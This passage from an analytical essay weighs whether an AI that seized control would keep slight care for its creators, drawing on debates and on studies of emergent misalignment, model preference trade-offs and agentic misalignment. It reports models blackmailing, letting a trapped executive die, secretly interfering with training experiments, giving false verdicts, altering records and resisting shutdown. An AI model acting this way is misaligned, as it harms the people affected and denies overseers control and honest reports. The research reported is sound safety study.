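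Caring about animals also doesn't always mean wanting them to go on existing. One commenter wishes chickens well and would spend a large part of his resources to end factory farming, but said he wouldn't mind a future without any chickens. Conservationists often have the opposite attitude and will cull individuals to save a species. An AI's creators would need it to want the people already alive to go on living, and neither attitude guarantees that.

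### Kindness that stops at the in-group

Another commenter thought Christiano greatly overestimated how common and how strong human kindness is. Humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and millions of people with ordinary views followed each of them. Whom people are kind to depends largely on whom they count as part of their in-group, and their kindness to humans and animals outside it can easily be zero. The commenter asked how many of your own children would have to face starvation before you killed a dog for meat. On this view, an AI that inherited a human degree of kindness could resemble anyone from Buddha to Stalin.

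One reply is that hungry people don't spare animals but rich people often do, as when billionaires buy farmland in Maine for nature reserves. An AI that has already taken control is much more like the billionaire than a starving person. This reply addresses cruelty that comes from need, but not genocide, since many of the people who carried out genocides were in no danger of starving and either didn't care about their victims or wanted them to suffer harm.

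Christiano's figure of a millionth is also an average over billions of people. If one person in ten gave a hundred-thousandth of their income to weak agents and the other nine gave nothing, humanity as a whole would pass his test, but a randomly chosen person would probably fail it. A single AI, or many copies of one, is more like the randomly chosen person. This matters less if the threshold is a trillionth. For someone with an income of $50,000, that is five millionths of a cent, and anyone who would brake for a cat gives up more than that. Most individuals would pass, as long as they had no reason to want the weak agents dead.

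Some do have such a reason, and the human example is also evidence for that. Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of other roughly human preferences, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies or holding arbitrary power over others. Christiano replied that he was arguing only against indifference.

### How much one case can show

The objection is that humans pick out one of their own peculiarities and assume that other minds share it, like a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Christiano agreed that this would be a mistake with art, since people would only think to ask whether an AI will like art because they happen to like it themselves. But he argued that any species that builds a powerful AI, even a species with no kindness at all, has reason to ask whether the AI will kill it,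 so humans don't ask this question just because they happen to be kind.

That seems right for the broad question of whether an AI gives any weight to its creators' preferences. Soares thought the sharpshooter objection still applied to the narrower claim that an AI would care about its creators in the intuitively reasonable way people usually mean by "care".

A second objection is that we should expect kindness to be rare among intelligent species, and that one example can't change that estimate much. How much it changes depends on how firmly you hold the estimate. Suppose you think that 5% of intelligent species are kind, and then learn that the first one you meet is kind. If you give your starting guess the same weight as a single observation, your estimate should rise to just over 50%. If you give it as much weight as if you had already examined a hundred species and found five kind ones,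 your estimate should rise only to 6%. Nobody has examined a hundred species, and Christiano replied that the case for rarity is a poorly grounded guess about which minds are easy to produce, and is weaker evidence than the one mind we can observe.

Some people treat kindness as one arbitrary goal among countless others, no more likely than a wish to fill the universe with some particular squiggle, so they expect it to make up far less than a trillionth of an AI's preferences. Christiano answered that this reasoning would have predicted the same for humans, yet kindness makes up more than a millionth of human preferences. Either kindness isn't that kind of arbitrary goal or humans are an extremely unlikely fluke, and he knew of no good argument that humans are a fluke.

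One could also object that humans are not the only case. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most evolved animals are nothing like humans when it comes to kindness. Male lions, for instance, routinely kill other males' cubs. If lions count, kindness looks less typical of evolved minds than the human example alone suggests. But a lion can't reflect on what another creature wants, and it has never had so many resources that helping a weaker species would take only a tiny share of them. Lions are therefore weak evidence about minds that could have both that ability and that abundance.

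The more serious limit is that AIs come from a different process than the evolution that produced human minds. The human example can shift our estimate for AIs only as far as the two processes are alike, and most of the remaining objections are about how alike they are.

### Does evolution explain kindness away?

One of these objections is that nobody has solved alignment, so nobody can make an AI kind. Christiano called this a non sequitur, because nobody was trying to make humans kind either. If kindness can arise without anyone aiming for it, our not having solved alignment doesn't rule it out in AIs.

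Another holds that human kindness is care for relatives or babies that misfires on strangers and animals. Christiano replied that, if so, selection could misfire similarly in AIs, since developers select them for doing things people like and for appearing kind. He also thought that humans had, if anything, stronger incentives to be unkind. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give this second point some support in *The Selfish Machine*. They describe natural selection as ruthlessly competitive, note that altruism evolves only under specific conditions, and infer that aliens may well share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for dominance. Such competition makes kindness in aliens look less likely, but it also means that some kindness survived in humans under unfavorable conditions.

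The most technical objection concerns the limits of the genome. Natural selection can shape a brain only indirectly, through about three billion DNA bases, which hold roughly 750 megabytes. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that genes for being a good friend were a simple way to achieve this. A complete guide to when lying is safe would not have fit in the genome. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains modern AIs, adjusts every number in the network directly. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of these numbers, which take up about a thousand times as much storage as the human genome. A network that large has room for a vast number of separate patterns for when to act like a friend, which makes actually being one less necessary.

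Christiano answered that AIs have imperfections too, and that he had never seen a convincing reason why human imperfections would lead to kindness and those of AIs wouldn't. He added that people can easily tell the powerful from the weak and their relatives from strangers, yet still care a little about all of them. The genome evidently had room for these distinctions, so a shortage of space can't by itself explain why the care extends so far. I think the argument still has some force for friendship and honesty, because faking them would have taken many more genes than having them, but less for a faint concern for creatures that could never repay it.

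### The accidents behind human kindness

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that human kindness depends on a series of historical accidents. Christiano, replying to an earlier explanation by Yudkowsky, summarized it as a list of about ten accidents and said it gave aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and machine-trained AIs a chance of about zero. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case themselves in 2025 in *Human Values Are Contingent*, also from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

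They begin with the way people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Early humans had to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each person had a similar brain to use as a template, so humans evolved a way of pretending to be the other person. The pretender ends up feeling some of what the other person feels, which is why we wince. Yudkowsky describes the next step in an older essay on the site Read the Sequences. Once people could feel what others felt, it took little more for them to want good things for others, first for relatives and then for allies who traded favors.

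Our ancestors were also bad at explicit calculation. They couldn't track exactly how closely they were related to everyone, and they had limited ability to deceive. Yudkowsky and Soares think that friendship, romantic love and family love therefore merged into general goodwill. Aliens who were good at arithmetic before they formed large groups might instead have instincts that distinguish precisely between an individual who shares 50% of their descent and one who shares only 12.5%. Aliens as closely related to one another as ants in a colony might not need a general sense of friendship.

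Yudkowsky and Soares also point to accidents of culture. They credit Christian belief in the equality of souls with helping to end most slavery, and doubt that humanity would have developed universal concern regardless of its history. This is the least convincing item on the list, at least for concern about weak creatures. The Indian emperor Ashoka restricted the slaughter of animals and provided medical care for them in the third century BC, long before Christianity. Different cultures have developed some concern for animals in different ways, although they all started with the same kind of brain.

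Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings like us. They think an AI is much less likely to care, because it has no humanlike body or brain to use as a template and has to learn what people are like from scratch. They compare expecting kindness from an AI to expecting a robot arm to be full of blood because the only arms you know are biological.

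Soares made a related argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a mind could get the same benefit from a record of honesty, from making its thoughts easy for others to check, or from merging with its allies. Even a mind that adopted some of its partners' goals would have to decide how many to adopt, how long to be patient, and how to guard against cheats. Soares expects that a very different mind would answer these questions in ways that humans wouldn't recognize as nice.

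The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees more of a pattern in the history. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), he describes niceness as giving some intrinsic weight to other agents' preferences. He suggests that people came to value it partly because agents with different values and roughly equal power do better when they can live together. If so, other social species would often face the same pressure, but an AI would face it only if it developed among agents it couldn't overpower.

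### Ten accidents, or ten chances

Christiano thought that a long list of causes for human kindness supported his side. If ten things each contributed a little, other species would probably have contributing causes too, though not the same ten, whereas humans might well be an extreme case if one strange event had made them kind. He also suspected that the ten were the ones most relevant to humans, and that anyone could list ten more.

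Suppose ten independent accidents each have an even chance of happening in a given species. If kindness requires all ten, only one species in 1,024 will have it, but if any one of them produces a little kindness, all but one in 1,024 will have at least a little. So we can't tell whether kindness is rare by counting its causes unless we also know how they combine.

Christiano saw no sign that the causes had to occur together, and thought they looked like separate contributions that add up. If so, the total also varies less from species to species. With ten independent causes of similar size, the spread relative to the average is about a third of what it would be with one. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the leaky template seems to depend on the inability to track relatives, since without that inability it might have produced sympathy only for kin. The need for allies and the influence of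 religion look more like separate additions. A single contribution would be enough to produce the tiny amount of care at issue, which favors Christiano's reading for evolved species.

The pressures toward kindness might be different for AIs than for humans, and there could be none at all. Christiano named some that might exist. Being kind to humans is a very good strategy for an AI in training, developers train it to imitate people who are known to be kind, and everyone around it expects it to appear kind. (The next section covers the evidence on how this has affected present-day language models.) As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky expected such pressures to produce the equivalent of a craving for ice cream, rather than kindness, once circumstances changed. Christiano replied that human circumstances had changed enormously too, and people had stayed kind. He thought the differences between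 humans and AIs might lower the chance that AIs would care to 50% or somewhat less, but that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

### Training that continues after the system is smart

Christiano found one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not yet very clever, and it has had little time to act since. If it had kept optimizing people as they grew smarter, they would eventually have become less kind, because they could have worked out when kindness benefited them and been kind only then. Developers, by contrast, continue to train an AI as it becomes smart.

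He thought this mattered only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage in training. He agreed that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness is a significant liability will eventually stop being kind. A system trained on software and mathematics may rarely face such tasks, while one trained to compete against others for money or territory may face them constantly. The likelihood of residual care therefore depends partly on what developers train their systems to do, and we can't learn that from the human example.

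Training can hardly penalize or reward a concern that affects a trillionth of an AI's choices. So if such a concern survives, it is probably left over from something larger that training did affect, such as a habit of considering what people want.

Soares gave some ground during the exchange. He restated Christiano's argument as putting the chance that an AI would care at about 50%, because the only minds we have seen turned out to care, then lowering it to perhaps 10% to allow for the accidents of human history, but not to 0.1%. He doubted that the human example supports this so clearly, since he thinks people who help weaker creatures usually also want to change them. Still, he moved towards expecting an AI to warp people rather than kill them, because preferences about existing agents might just be a common result when a mind's drives settle. He thought this could plausibly support a chance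 of at least one in a thousand. Earlier in the thread, he had written that he wasn't sure he would put the chance of people simply ending up dead above 90%.

One commenter wrote that Christiano had persuaded him that evolved aliens were somewhat more than 5% likely to be kind, but he still thought AIs were unlikely to be, because training continues as they get smarter. He also expected nobody to manage to instil kindness deliberately before a takeover. He added that an AI might behave kindly, and researchers might even find an accurate understanding of kindness inside it, without the AI valuing kindness.

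## What present-day language models show

Language models, like humans, provide evidence about whether an AI would care about its creators. The advantage of models is that researchers can train one to go wrong on purpose and then see how it treats people.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it to be a helpful and harmless assistant, largely by rewarding the answers that human or automated raters prefer. A system trained this way is very different from a mind picked at random from all possible minds.

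In an essay on whether AIs will be too alien to be safe, Carlsmith contrasts the training of language models with human evolution. Natural selection could not make humans want to spread their genes, because until recently humans had no concept of genes. A language model learns very early what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It could understand these ideas without caring about them, but Carlsmith thinks that learning them so early makes them more likely to shape the model's motives. The same reasoning applies to both concern and contempt for people, since human writing contains plenty of each.

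The good behaviour of ordinary models is only indirect evidence, because the dispute is about an AI that has already turned against its developers' wishes. Models that have become misaligned provide more direct evidence.

### Narrow training, broad hostility

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on computer code with security flaws. Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on a particular task, and developers expect it to change little else. But the model also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity.

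These answers look hostile rather than indifferent. An indifferent AI harms people when it gains something from it, and the model gained nothing by telling a user to electrocute themselves. Under the earlier condition for sparing the creators, the model behaved as if the rival preference v were large, rather than as if the weight of care w were merely too small.

Betley's group also trained a model on the same code, presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. A plausible explanation is that the original model learned what sort of character would give such code to an unsuspecting user, and then became more like that character in other contexts too.

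*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether the character existed before fine-tuning. A network represents concepts as patterns in its internal activity, and the researchers found a small set of patterns, already present before fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. The more strongly the researchers added the patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the more often it was misaligned, up to 45.4%. The model had apparently already learned a hostile character, presumably from human writing, and the bad data brought it out.

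Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar explanation for some of its own test results. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company points out that AIs in science fiction often rebel when someone tries to switch them off, and that models trained on these stories may repeat the pattern under pressure. Training on better stories may not be a lasting remedy. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models trained on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. The text affected how often they misbehaved at first. But after the researchers fine-tuned them on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, all four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on extra material about well-behaved AIs.

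*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a possible reason why training a model to behave badly on one task can make it behave badly in general. Soligo and colleagues proposed that the general behavior is easier to learn than the narrow one. If that is right, it weakens Christiano's argument from messy preferences, which depends on those preferences varying independently, because training that corrupts an AI's preferences about code may also corrupt its preferences about people.

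Domingues and colleagues measured how much of the character changes. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, using 3,202 test items and leaving out those on the same subject as the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score was

(r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r).

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer showed the behaviour. A rise from 10% to 55%, for example, scores 0.5. For anti-human sentiment, average scores ranged from 0.000 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.462 for Ministral-3-14B, and five of the eight models scored between 0.23 and 0.36. The two most recently released models barely changed on this measure, but that may not be a sign of progress, since the fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual network.

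The eight behaviours did not all rise together. Deception increased in every model, and two models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. But anti-human sentiment followed the overall rate closely. Scores on the usual eight-question test of misalignment explained 79% of the variation in anti-human sentiment, compared with 28% of the variation in deception. In these models, hostility to people mostly came with general misalignment, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a model could go wrong in other ways and still, by luck, care about people.

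### What models would trade for a life

A hostile answer does not show how much a model would give up in order to hurt or help someone. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such trade-offs in 23 ordinary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ that best fitted the answers, on the assumption that the chance of preferring x to y is

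Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. For things that come in quantities, such as lives, they fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b and used the curves to work out exchange rates.

GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Larger models were generally more opposed to an AI gaining power through physical force, but also to having their own values changed.

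If these choices reflect real preferences, GPT-4o cares about people, but very unequally. The dispute over residual care is about factors of a billion, so a tenfold bias against Americans would hardly affect whether they survive. The fitted curves also have diminishing returns, and in the earlier model diminishing returns give the creators a share even when the weight of care is tiny. But nobody asked the models to choose between humanity and a galaxy, and a curve that fits small numbers may not hold on that scale. The preference for AIs over some people is more worrying, because a rival preference can outweigh care however few resources it would take to spare people.

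Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such preferences stay the same when a model is doing another task. They asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these with choices made without a writing task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices across all their experiments. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The exchange rates between outcomes changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

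Rankings within the categories of human life and self-preservation were among the least stable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changes what a model prefers or only its guess about what the user expects. If only the guess changes, the exchange rates describe the role the model is playing, and an AI with real power might play a different role.

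### When a goal conflicts with a life

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would harm people to protect their own goals. Each model acted as an agent in a fictional company and could read the company's emails, which might reveal that someone planned to replace the model or that the company's goals now conflicted with the model's. Some models used blackmail. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes the most extreme scenario, which Anthropic called highly improbable. An executive was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the models often let the executive die.

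That behavior fits indifference, but it also fits a model that cared somewhat about the executive and more about its goal. One way to tell these apart is to vary how bad the harm is and how much the goal matters. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) does this with Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It combines 14 goals with 18 harms, ranging from short delays to a hundred deaths, to make 252 conflicts in which the model had to do the harm or lose the goal.

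First they asked the model to compare the goals with one another, and then the harms, which gave each goal an importance G and each harm a severity H. They then tested whether a simple sum predicted its choices:

log-odds of choosing harm ≈ α + βG − γH.

γ would be zero for an indifferent agent, but severity mattered at least as much as importance. The sum explained 56% of the variation in conflicts the researchers had held back, compared with 30% for severity alone and 23% for importance alone. So this model was partly caring, in the sense that it was less willing to cause more severe harm, but an important enough goal could outweigh its reluctance.

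If an AI followed the same rule, its small motivations would matter more after a takeover than during one, as Greenblatt thinks, because much less of its goal would then be at stake. But this extrapolates a long way from a formula fitted to one fairly small model.

The same model's behaviour also depended heavily on how the researchers posed the conflict. The table shows the results for 94 of the conflicts, each set in a fictional scenario.

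| How the model met the conflict | How often it chose harm |
|---|---|
| Picks one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Acts by calling a software tool | 73.8% |
| Works in a mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Works in a mailbox, with the facts open but the option left to infer | 25.4% |
| Works in a mailbox and has to find the facts itself | 2.8% |

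The last figure, 2.8%, is less reassuring than it seems. In 84% of those runs the model never reached a decision, and it refused to do harm in only about 13%. The low figure therefore mostly reflects a lack of persistence rather than kindness.

A refusal can also come from general caution rather than concern for people. *ManagerBench* (2025) can separate the two by putting models in the position of a manager who could meet a target by causing harm, which falls on people in some scenarios and only on objects in others. A model that protects people but accepts damage to objects has something closer to the concern at issue here than a model that avoids both equally, which is just cautious.

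### Disobedience on principle

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new failures found in simulations with models from six companies. In many of these failures, the model disobeyed because it thought its instructions were wrong.

One scenario involved an experiment that would supposedly remove a model's ability to say it withdrew consent to further training. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Most of the other models also interfered at times, but they nearly always told the team.

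In another experiment, models judged whether a second model had followed its instructions. The second model had not, because it objected to helping with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AIs. When the researchers said that an honest verdict would be used to train future models out of such refusals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong verdict 74.4% of the time. When they said that an honest verdict would protect the refusals, the figure fell to 3.3%. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong verdicts, but the researchers had picked cases that Claude models tend to find morally important.

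These models were misaligned in the sense that they acted against their operators' wishes, but they still seemed to care about someone, often another AI. An AI that seized power out of this kind of conviction could care a great deal and still not give its creators priority.

The same study found behaviour that looked more like indifference. When a fictional company founder asked for help misleading investors, DeepSeek V4 altered records in all 20 runs in ways that could hide evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 13 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Lynch and colleagues think that models which went along with harmful requests had generally failed to notice the harm. That explanation fits GPT-5.5, which recognized the fraud in some other runs and disobeyed the founder by warning the investors. In a separate simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro put its own continued existence ahead of an order to shut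 down.

These figures don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, and most of the rates come from only 20 runs per model. In 12 of its 20 runs of the consent scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro also produced text saying that it might be in a test.

### Human motives or ruthless search

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, thinks that people who worry about alignment often count the bad behaviour of current models as evidence and ignore the good. He notes that fairly simple training has produced decent behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. When models misbehave, it is mostly for reasons a person can recognize, such as being helpful, preventing harm, finishing a task, staying in character or perhaps surviving. He had seen no especially worrying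 case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal.

The newer experiments mostly fit that description. If it also holds for the AIs that might take over, they are less likely to be completely indifferent to people, because human-like characters usually have some attitude to people. But that attitude could be hatred, so Carlsmith's observation is better evidence that an AI would not be indifferent than that it would be kind.

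He still finds it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look very strange if we understood them properly, and says some of the reasoning recorded in research by Apollo and OpenAI struck him as "fairly creepy". His hope for safety rests mainly on AIs that refuse to go rogue, whatever else they want. Such refusals would do little for the creators after a takeover, since any AI that had taken over would already have gone rogue. The creators would then depend on what the AI wanted to happen to them.

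Byrnes thinks evidence from today's models does not carry over to superintelligence at all, because he expects a superintelligence to rely on searching for effective actions rather than on imitating people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says such a search can lead from "it's good if the human is happy" to forcibly drugging the human, and from "it's bad to lie" to "it's bad to get caught lying".

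Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for thousands of years, in the hope that they will have developed new sciences by the time it is opened. Humanity did something similar, since our ancestors had no one to teach them the sciences. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks it would have to depend on whether the ideas helped achieve goals. Over time, this selection would dilute whatever the models had first learned from people. Byrnes concludes that either language models never become superintelligent and another kind of AI does, or they get there by becoming ruthless.

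A commenter objected that humans also invent things by pursuing goals, and their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might copy both the inventiveness and the instincts. Byrnes answered that today's models can imitate someone who knows no category theory (a branch of mathematics) and someone who has studied it for a month, but not the learning that turns one into the other. The commenter also questioned Byrnes's belief that models get nearly all their abilities from pretraining, since developers increasingly use reinforcement learning. The commenter still thought that developers who tried to build such an inventive system would probably make it ruthless by accident.

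How much the experiments count therefore depends on whether a model keeps the character it learned from people as reinforcement learning takes it beyond human ability. Emergent misalignment gives reason to doubt that it will, because a small amount of narrow training can change that character a great deal. But an AI that is ruthless about means might still let people survive. In Byrnes's example, the AI wants the human to be happy, so it drugs them and presumably keeps them alive. His superintelligence is deadly because he also assumes that its goals don't include people, or include them in a way that their deaths could satisfy.

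### Acting nice and being nice

In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating alignment as a single scale. An AI that acts nice 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and people should not expect it to give them a respectable share of the future.

Suppose one AI cares about people but makes mistakes in 5% of cases, while another wants only high ratings, which considerate behaviour earns in 95% of cases. They would get the same test results, but once neither needed anyone's ratings, only the first would still have a reason to keep people alive. Bad test results are just as easy to misread. A model that gives hostile answers 28% of the time does not put 28% of its weight on hurting people, and one that fails every test might still care enough to give up a billionth of its resources for people.

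Models in tests also have few options. They can usually answer, refuse or use a handful of tools, and treating people well is the best of these choices for many different goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humane behaviour in these conditions is fairly weak evidence of what an AI would do once it was smarter and could reshape the world. Some of the good behaviour may also depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%.

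To test directly whether an AI cares slightly about people, researchers would have to give it a choice that it believed was real, in which sparing people meant giving up about a billionth of everything it could ever have. They cannot give any present model that choice. The first AI to face it would be far more capable, and might already have revised its goals.

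## Whether the care would survive reflection and competition

Suppose an AI still cares a little about its creators when it takes over. It will keep changing afterwards as it learns more, revises its values and builds other AIs. It might conclude on reflection that its creators deserve no special concern, or it might keep caring but lose out to competing AIs that don't.

### Would the concept hold together?

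In a 2023 exchange with Christiano, Oliver Habryka said he didn't expect an AI's care for people to survive reflection. He found it plausible, though unlikely overall, that an AI of roughly human ability would care about people in something like the human way. Christiano had defined this care as respecting the preferences of existing weak agents. Habryka suspected that "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" are all confused concepts, and that a much more capable mind would replace them with better ones.

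Habryka compared kindness with the wish for a continuous stream of consciousness. The wish seems simple today because nobody can copy a person or edit their memories. If people could do both, they would have to decide whether a copy with altered memories was still them, and they might well disagree. Habryka thinks an AI's idea of kindness could likewise develop in thousands or even millions of different ways, depending on details of its starting point. He expects few of the resulting versions to give present-day humans what they want.

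Whether today's humans survive depends most on whether the AI cares about existing people in particular. People usually give priority to those who are already alive, but an AI might drop that priority as status-quo bias, a preference for things merely because they already exist. Habryka thinks he would more likely than not drop it himself and end up giving no special consideration to whoever happened to be alive in 2022.

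An AI that dropped its special concern for existing people would doom its creators even if it cared a great deal about minds in general. On Ord's figures, the stars within reach could power roughly 4 × 10⁴⁴ minds at 100 watts each, and a month's delay loses room for about 6 × 10³³ of them. An AI that counted possible minds equally with existing ones would not give up that many to save eight billion people. It would wait only if it counted each existing person about 10²⁴ times as much as a possible one, or if it treated the survival of existing people as a separate good, as Christiano had in mind.

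He replied that impartiality between existing creatures and those not yet created is typical of utilitarianism but rare elsewhere. He also doubted that humans, given enough time to think, would collectively eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing agents. Habryka answered that he meant something more general than impartiality. He gave the example of someone from a pre-modern society, who might find it strange that people today do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. People stopped because they came to think that "god" describes nothing real, not because they decided to be harsh to the gods, and any remaining fondness for the old gods is mostly aesthetic.

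A commenter in the 2024 discussion made a similar point by imagining three-year-olds building an AI. The children might debate whether it would be kind to stuffed animals, and the obvious answer would be no. The commenter wondered whether minds much more mature than ours would also outgrow empathy for kittens, but wasn't sure.

Children stop worrying about a toy's welfare when they learn that it can't feel anything, and many people stopped making offerings to gods when they stopped believing in them. An AI can't discover that its creators don't exist. It might find that "preference" is a poor description of what goes on in their heads, but a better description needn't end its concern. People learned that their children are made of atoms and went on loving them. The analogy with gods therefore shows that care could change form, but it is weaker evidence that care would vanish. Equal treatment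 of possible minds is a more serious threat to an AI's care for its creators, because the AI could adopt it without discovering any new fact about them.

### Would an AI protect its own care?

An agent that cares about something has a reason to keep caring, because otherwise its future self may not look after it. Another participant in the 2023 thread applied this to reflection, arguing that agents won't put themselves through a process if they can predict that the result would horrify them, and that an AI with even a little kindness would therefore steer its own development so that it remained recognizably kind. A further comment said that a nice person doesn't try to be as nice as possible. On this view, concern for weak agents needn't push an AI towards a bizarre extreme of respect for them, and it would also influence how the AI revised its other values and concepts.

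Habryka replied that he didn't expect the process to feel horrifying from the inside. He gave the example of people who come to endorse hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. They were comfortable with their reasoning, but he finds it deeply horrifying. An AI would start from different assumptions and have different standards for good reflection, so it could approve of every step and still reach a conclusion that appalled its creators.

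He is right that an AI's approval of its final ethics doesn't guarantee its creators' approval. But the creators could dislike most of those ethics and still survive under them. One commenter illustrated this with fish. People who want to help fish might disagree about whether to make them feel good, keep them in surroundings like their natural ones, or interfere with them as little as possible. By any of those standards, there is probably something better to do than kill them. If an AI's care splits into a thousand versions, the creators' survival depends on how many rule out killing them. In the fish example, most versions concerned with the actual fish would rule it out, but a version that compares them with better fish that could replace them might not.

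Greenblatt thought Habryka's view implied that many humans, on reflection, would let humanity die out and use the resources for something else, which he found implausible. He could imagine deciding to end copies of himself to free resources for better things, but only because he would accept that decision today. He thought he would keep alive anyone who preferred not to die. Habryka replied that Greenblatt couldn't yet know how he would care about other people's preferences after so much reflection, and probably wouldn't endorse what AIs, or even many other humans, concluded. Another participant was quite confident that they would want to respect weak agents on reflection. They felt the same duty to bacteria, which they thought should all go vegan and survive.

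Nobody has reflected for as long or as thoroughly as either side imagines, so both sides rely mostly on intuition. Even some who expect AIs to spare people share part of Habryka's doubt. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that AIs would probably keep humans alive if doing so took very few resources, but that no view giving special value to people alive today seemed stable under reflection.

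Reflection also takes time, and the AI has to decide early what to do with its creators. Greenblatt expects many agents to make trades and binding commitments before they have finished thinking, which would give their early values a lasting influence. An AI might move people into shelters in its first months and commit itself to maintaining them, and its later self might keep that commitment even if it saw no point in it. So Habryka's argument rules out the creators' survival only if the AI stops giving existing people any priority after reflecting, and either reflects before it commits itself or can't bind its later self.

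### Respect for boundaries as a constraint

Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *But why would the AI kill us?*, suggested a form of care that might avoid the comparison with possible minds. AIs that learn messy values from human culture may well come to respect the boundaries of moral patients, beings whose treatment matters morally. Such an AI would leave humans alone because they already exist, and would do the same for a species of octopus people, but it would have no wish to create humans if there were none. Possible minds have no competing claim under this norm, because a mind that doesn't exist has no boundaries to violate.

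A norm of this kind can also act as a constraint instead of a preference. An AI with residual care will still sacrifice its creators if doing so gains it more than w, the weight of that care. An AI that treats the norm as a constraint pursues its main goals as well as it can, but considers only plans that trample on nobody, so no gain can justify breaking the norm and the size of w doesn't matter.

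Nesov once found this implausible, because a superintelligence could have any goal and would seem to lose something by holding back. But someone has to choose its goals. If the first AIs are messy minds with norms and tastes, and know how to align their successors, they won't build successors whose behaviour offends them, even if a successor without the norm could achieve more. Nesov calls the result a "deontological prior" on the successors' goals, a presumption in favour of rules about how to act. Nesov accepts that if the first AIs don't mind wiping out humanity, their successors won't either.

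In the exchange with Habryka, Nesov described the simplest version as strict non-intervention. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a sealed computation and let it run indefinitely on some allotment of computing power. The AI wouldn't need to work out what people want, but it also wouldn't protect them from disasters they caused inside the sealed world.

Nesov's proposal assumes that the first AIs can align their successors, although their own existence would show that humans had failed at the same task. They would be more capable than their makers and might refuse to build anything they couldn't align, but that caution could make them fall behind rivals. The norm also has to cover the right things. One commenter in the 2024 discussion expected a superintelligence with rules but no kind goals to bring about a future without humans while breaking none of the rules, much as people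 wipe out animals as a side effect of other projects. A rule against killing, for example, might not forbid building solar collectors that block the Earth's sunlight. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* concludes that giving AIs rule-based morality is "no royal road to safe AI", partly because the rules might create dangers of their own.

### Care that gets outgrown

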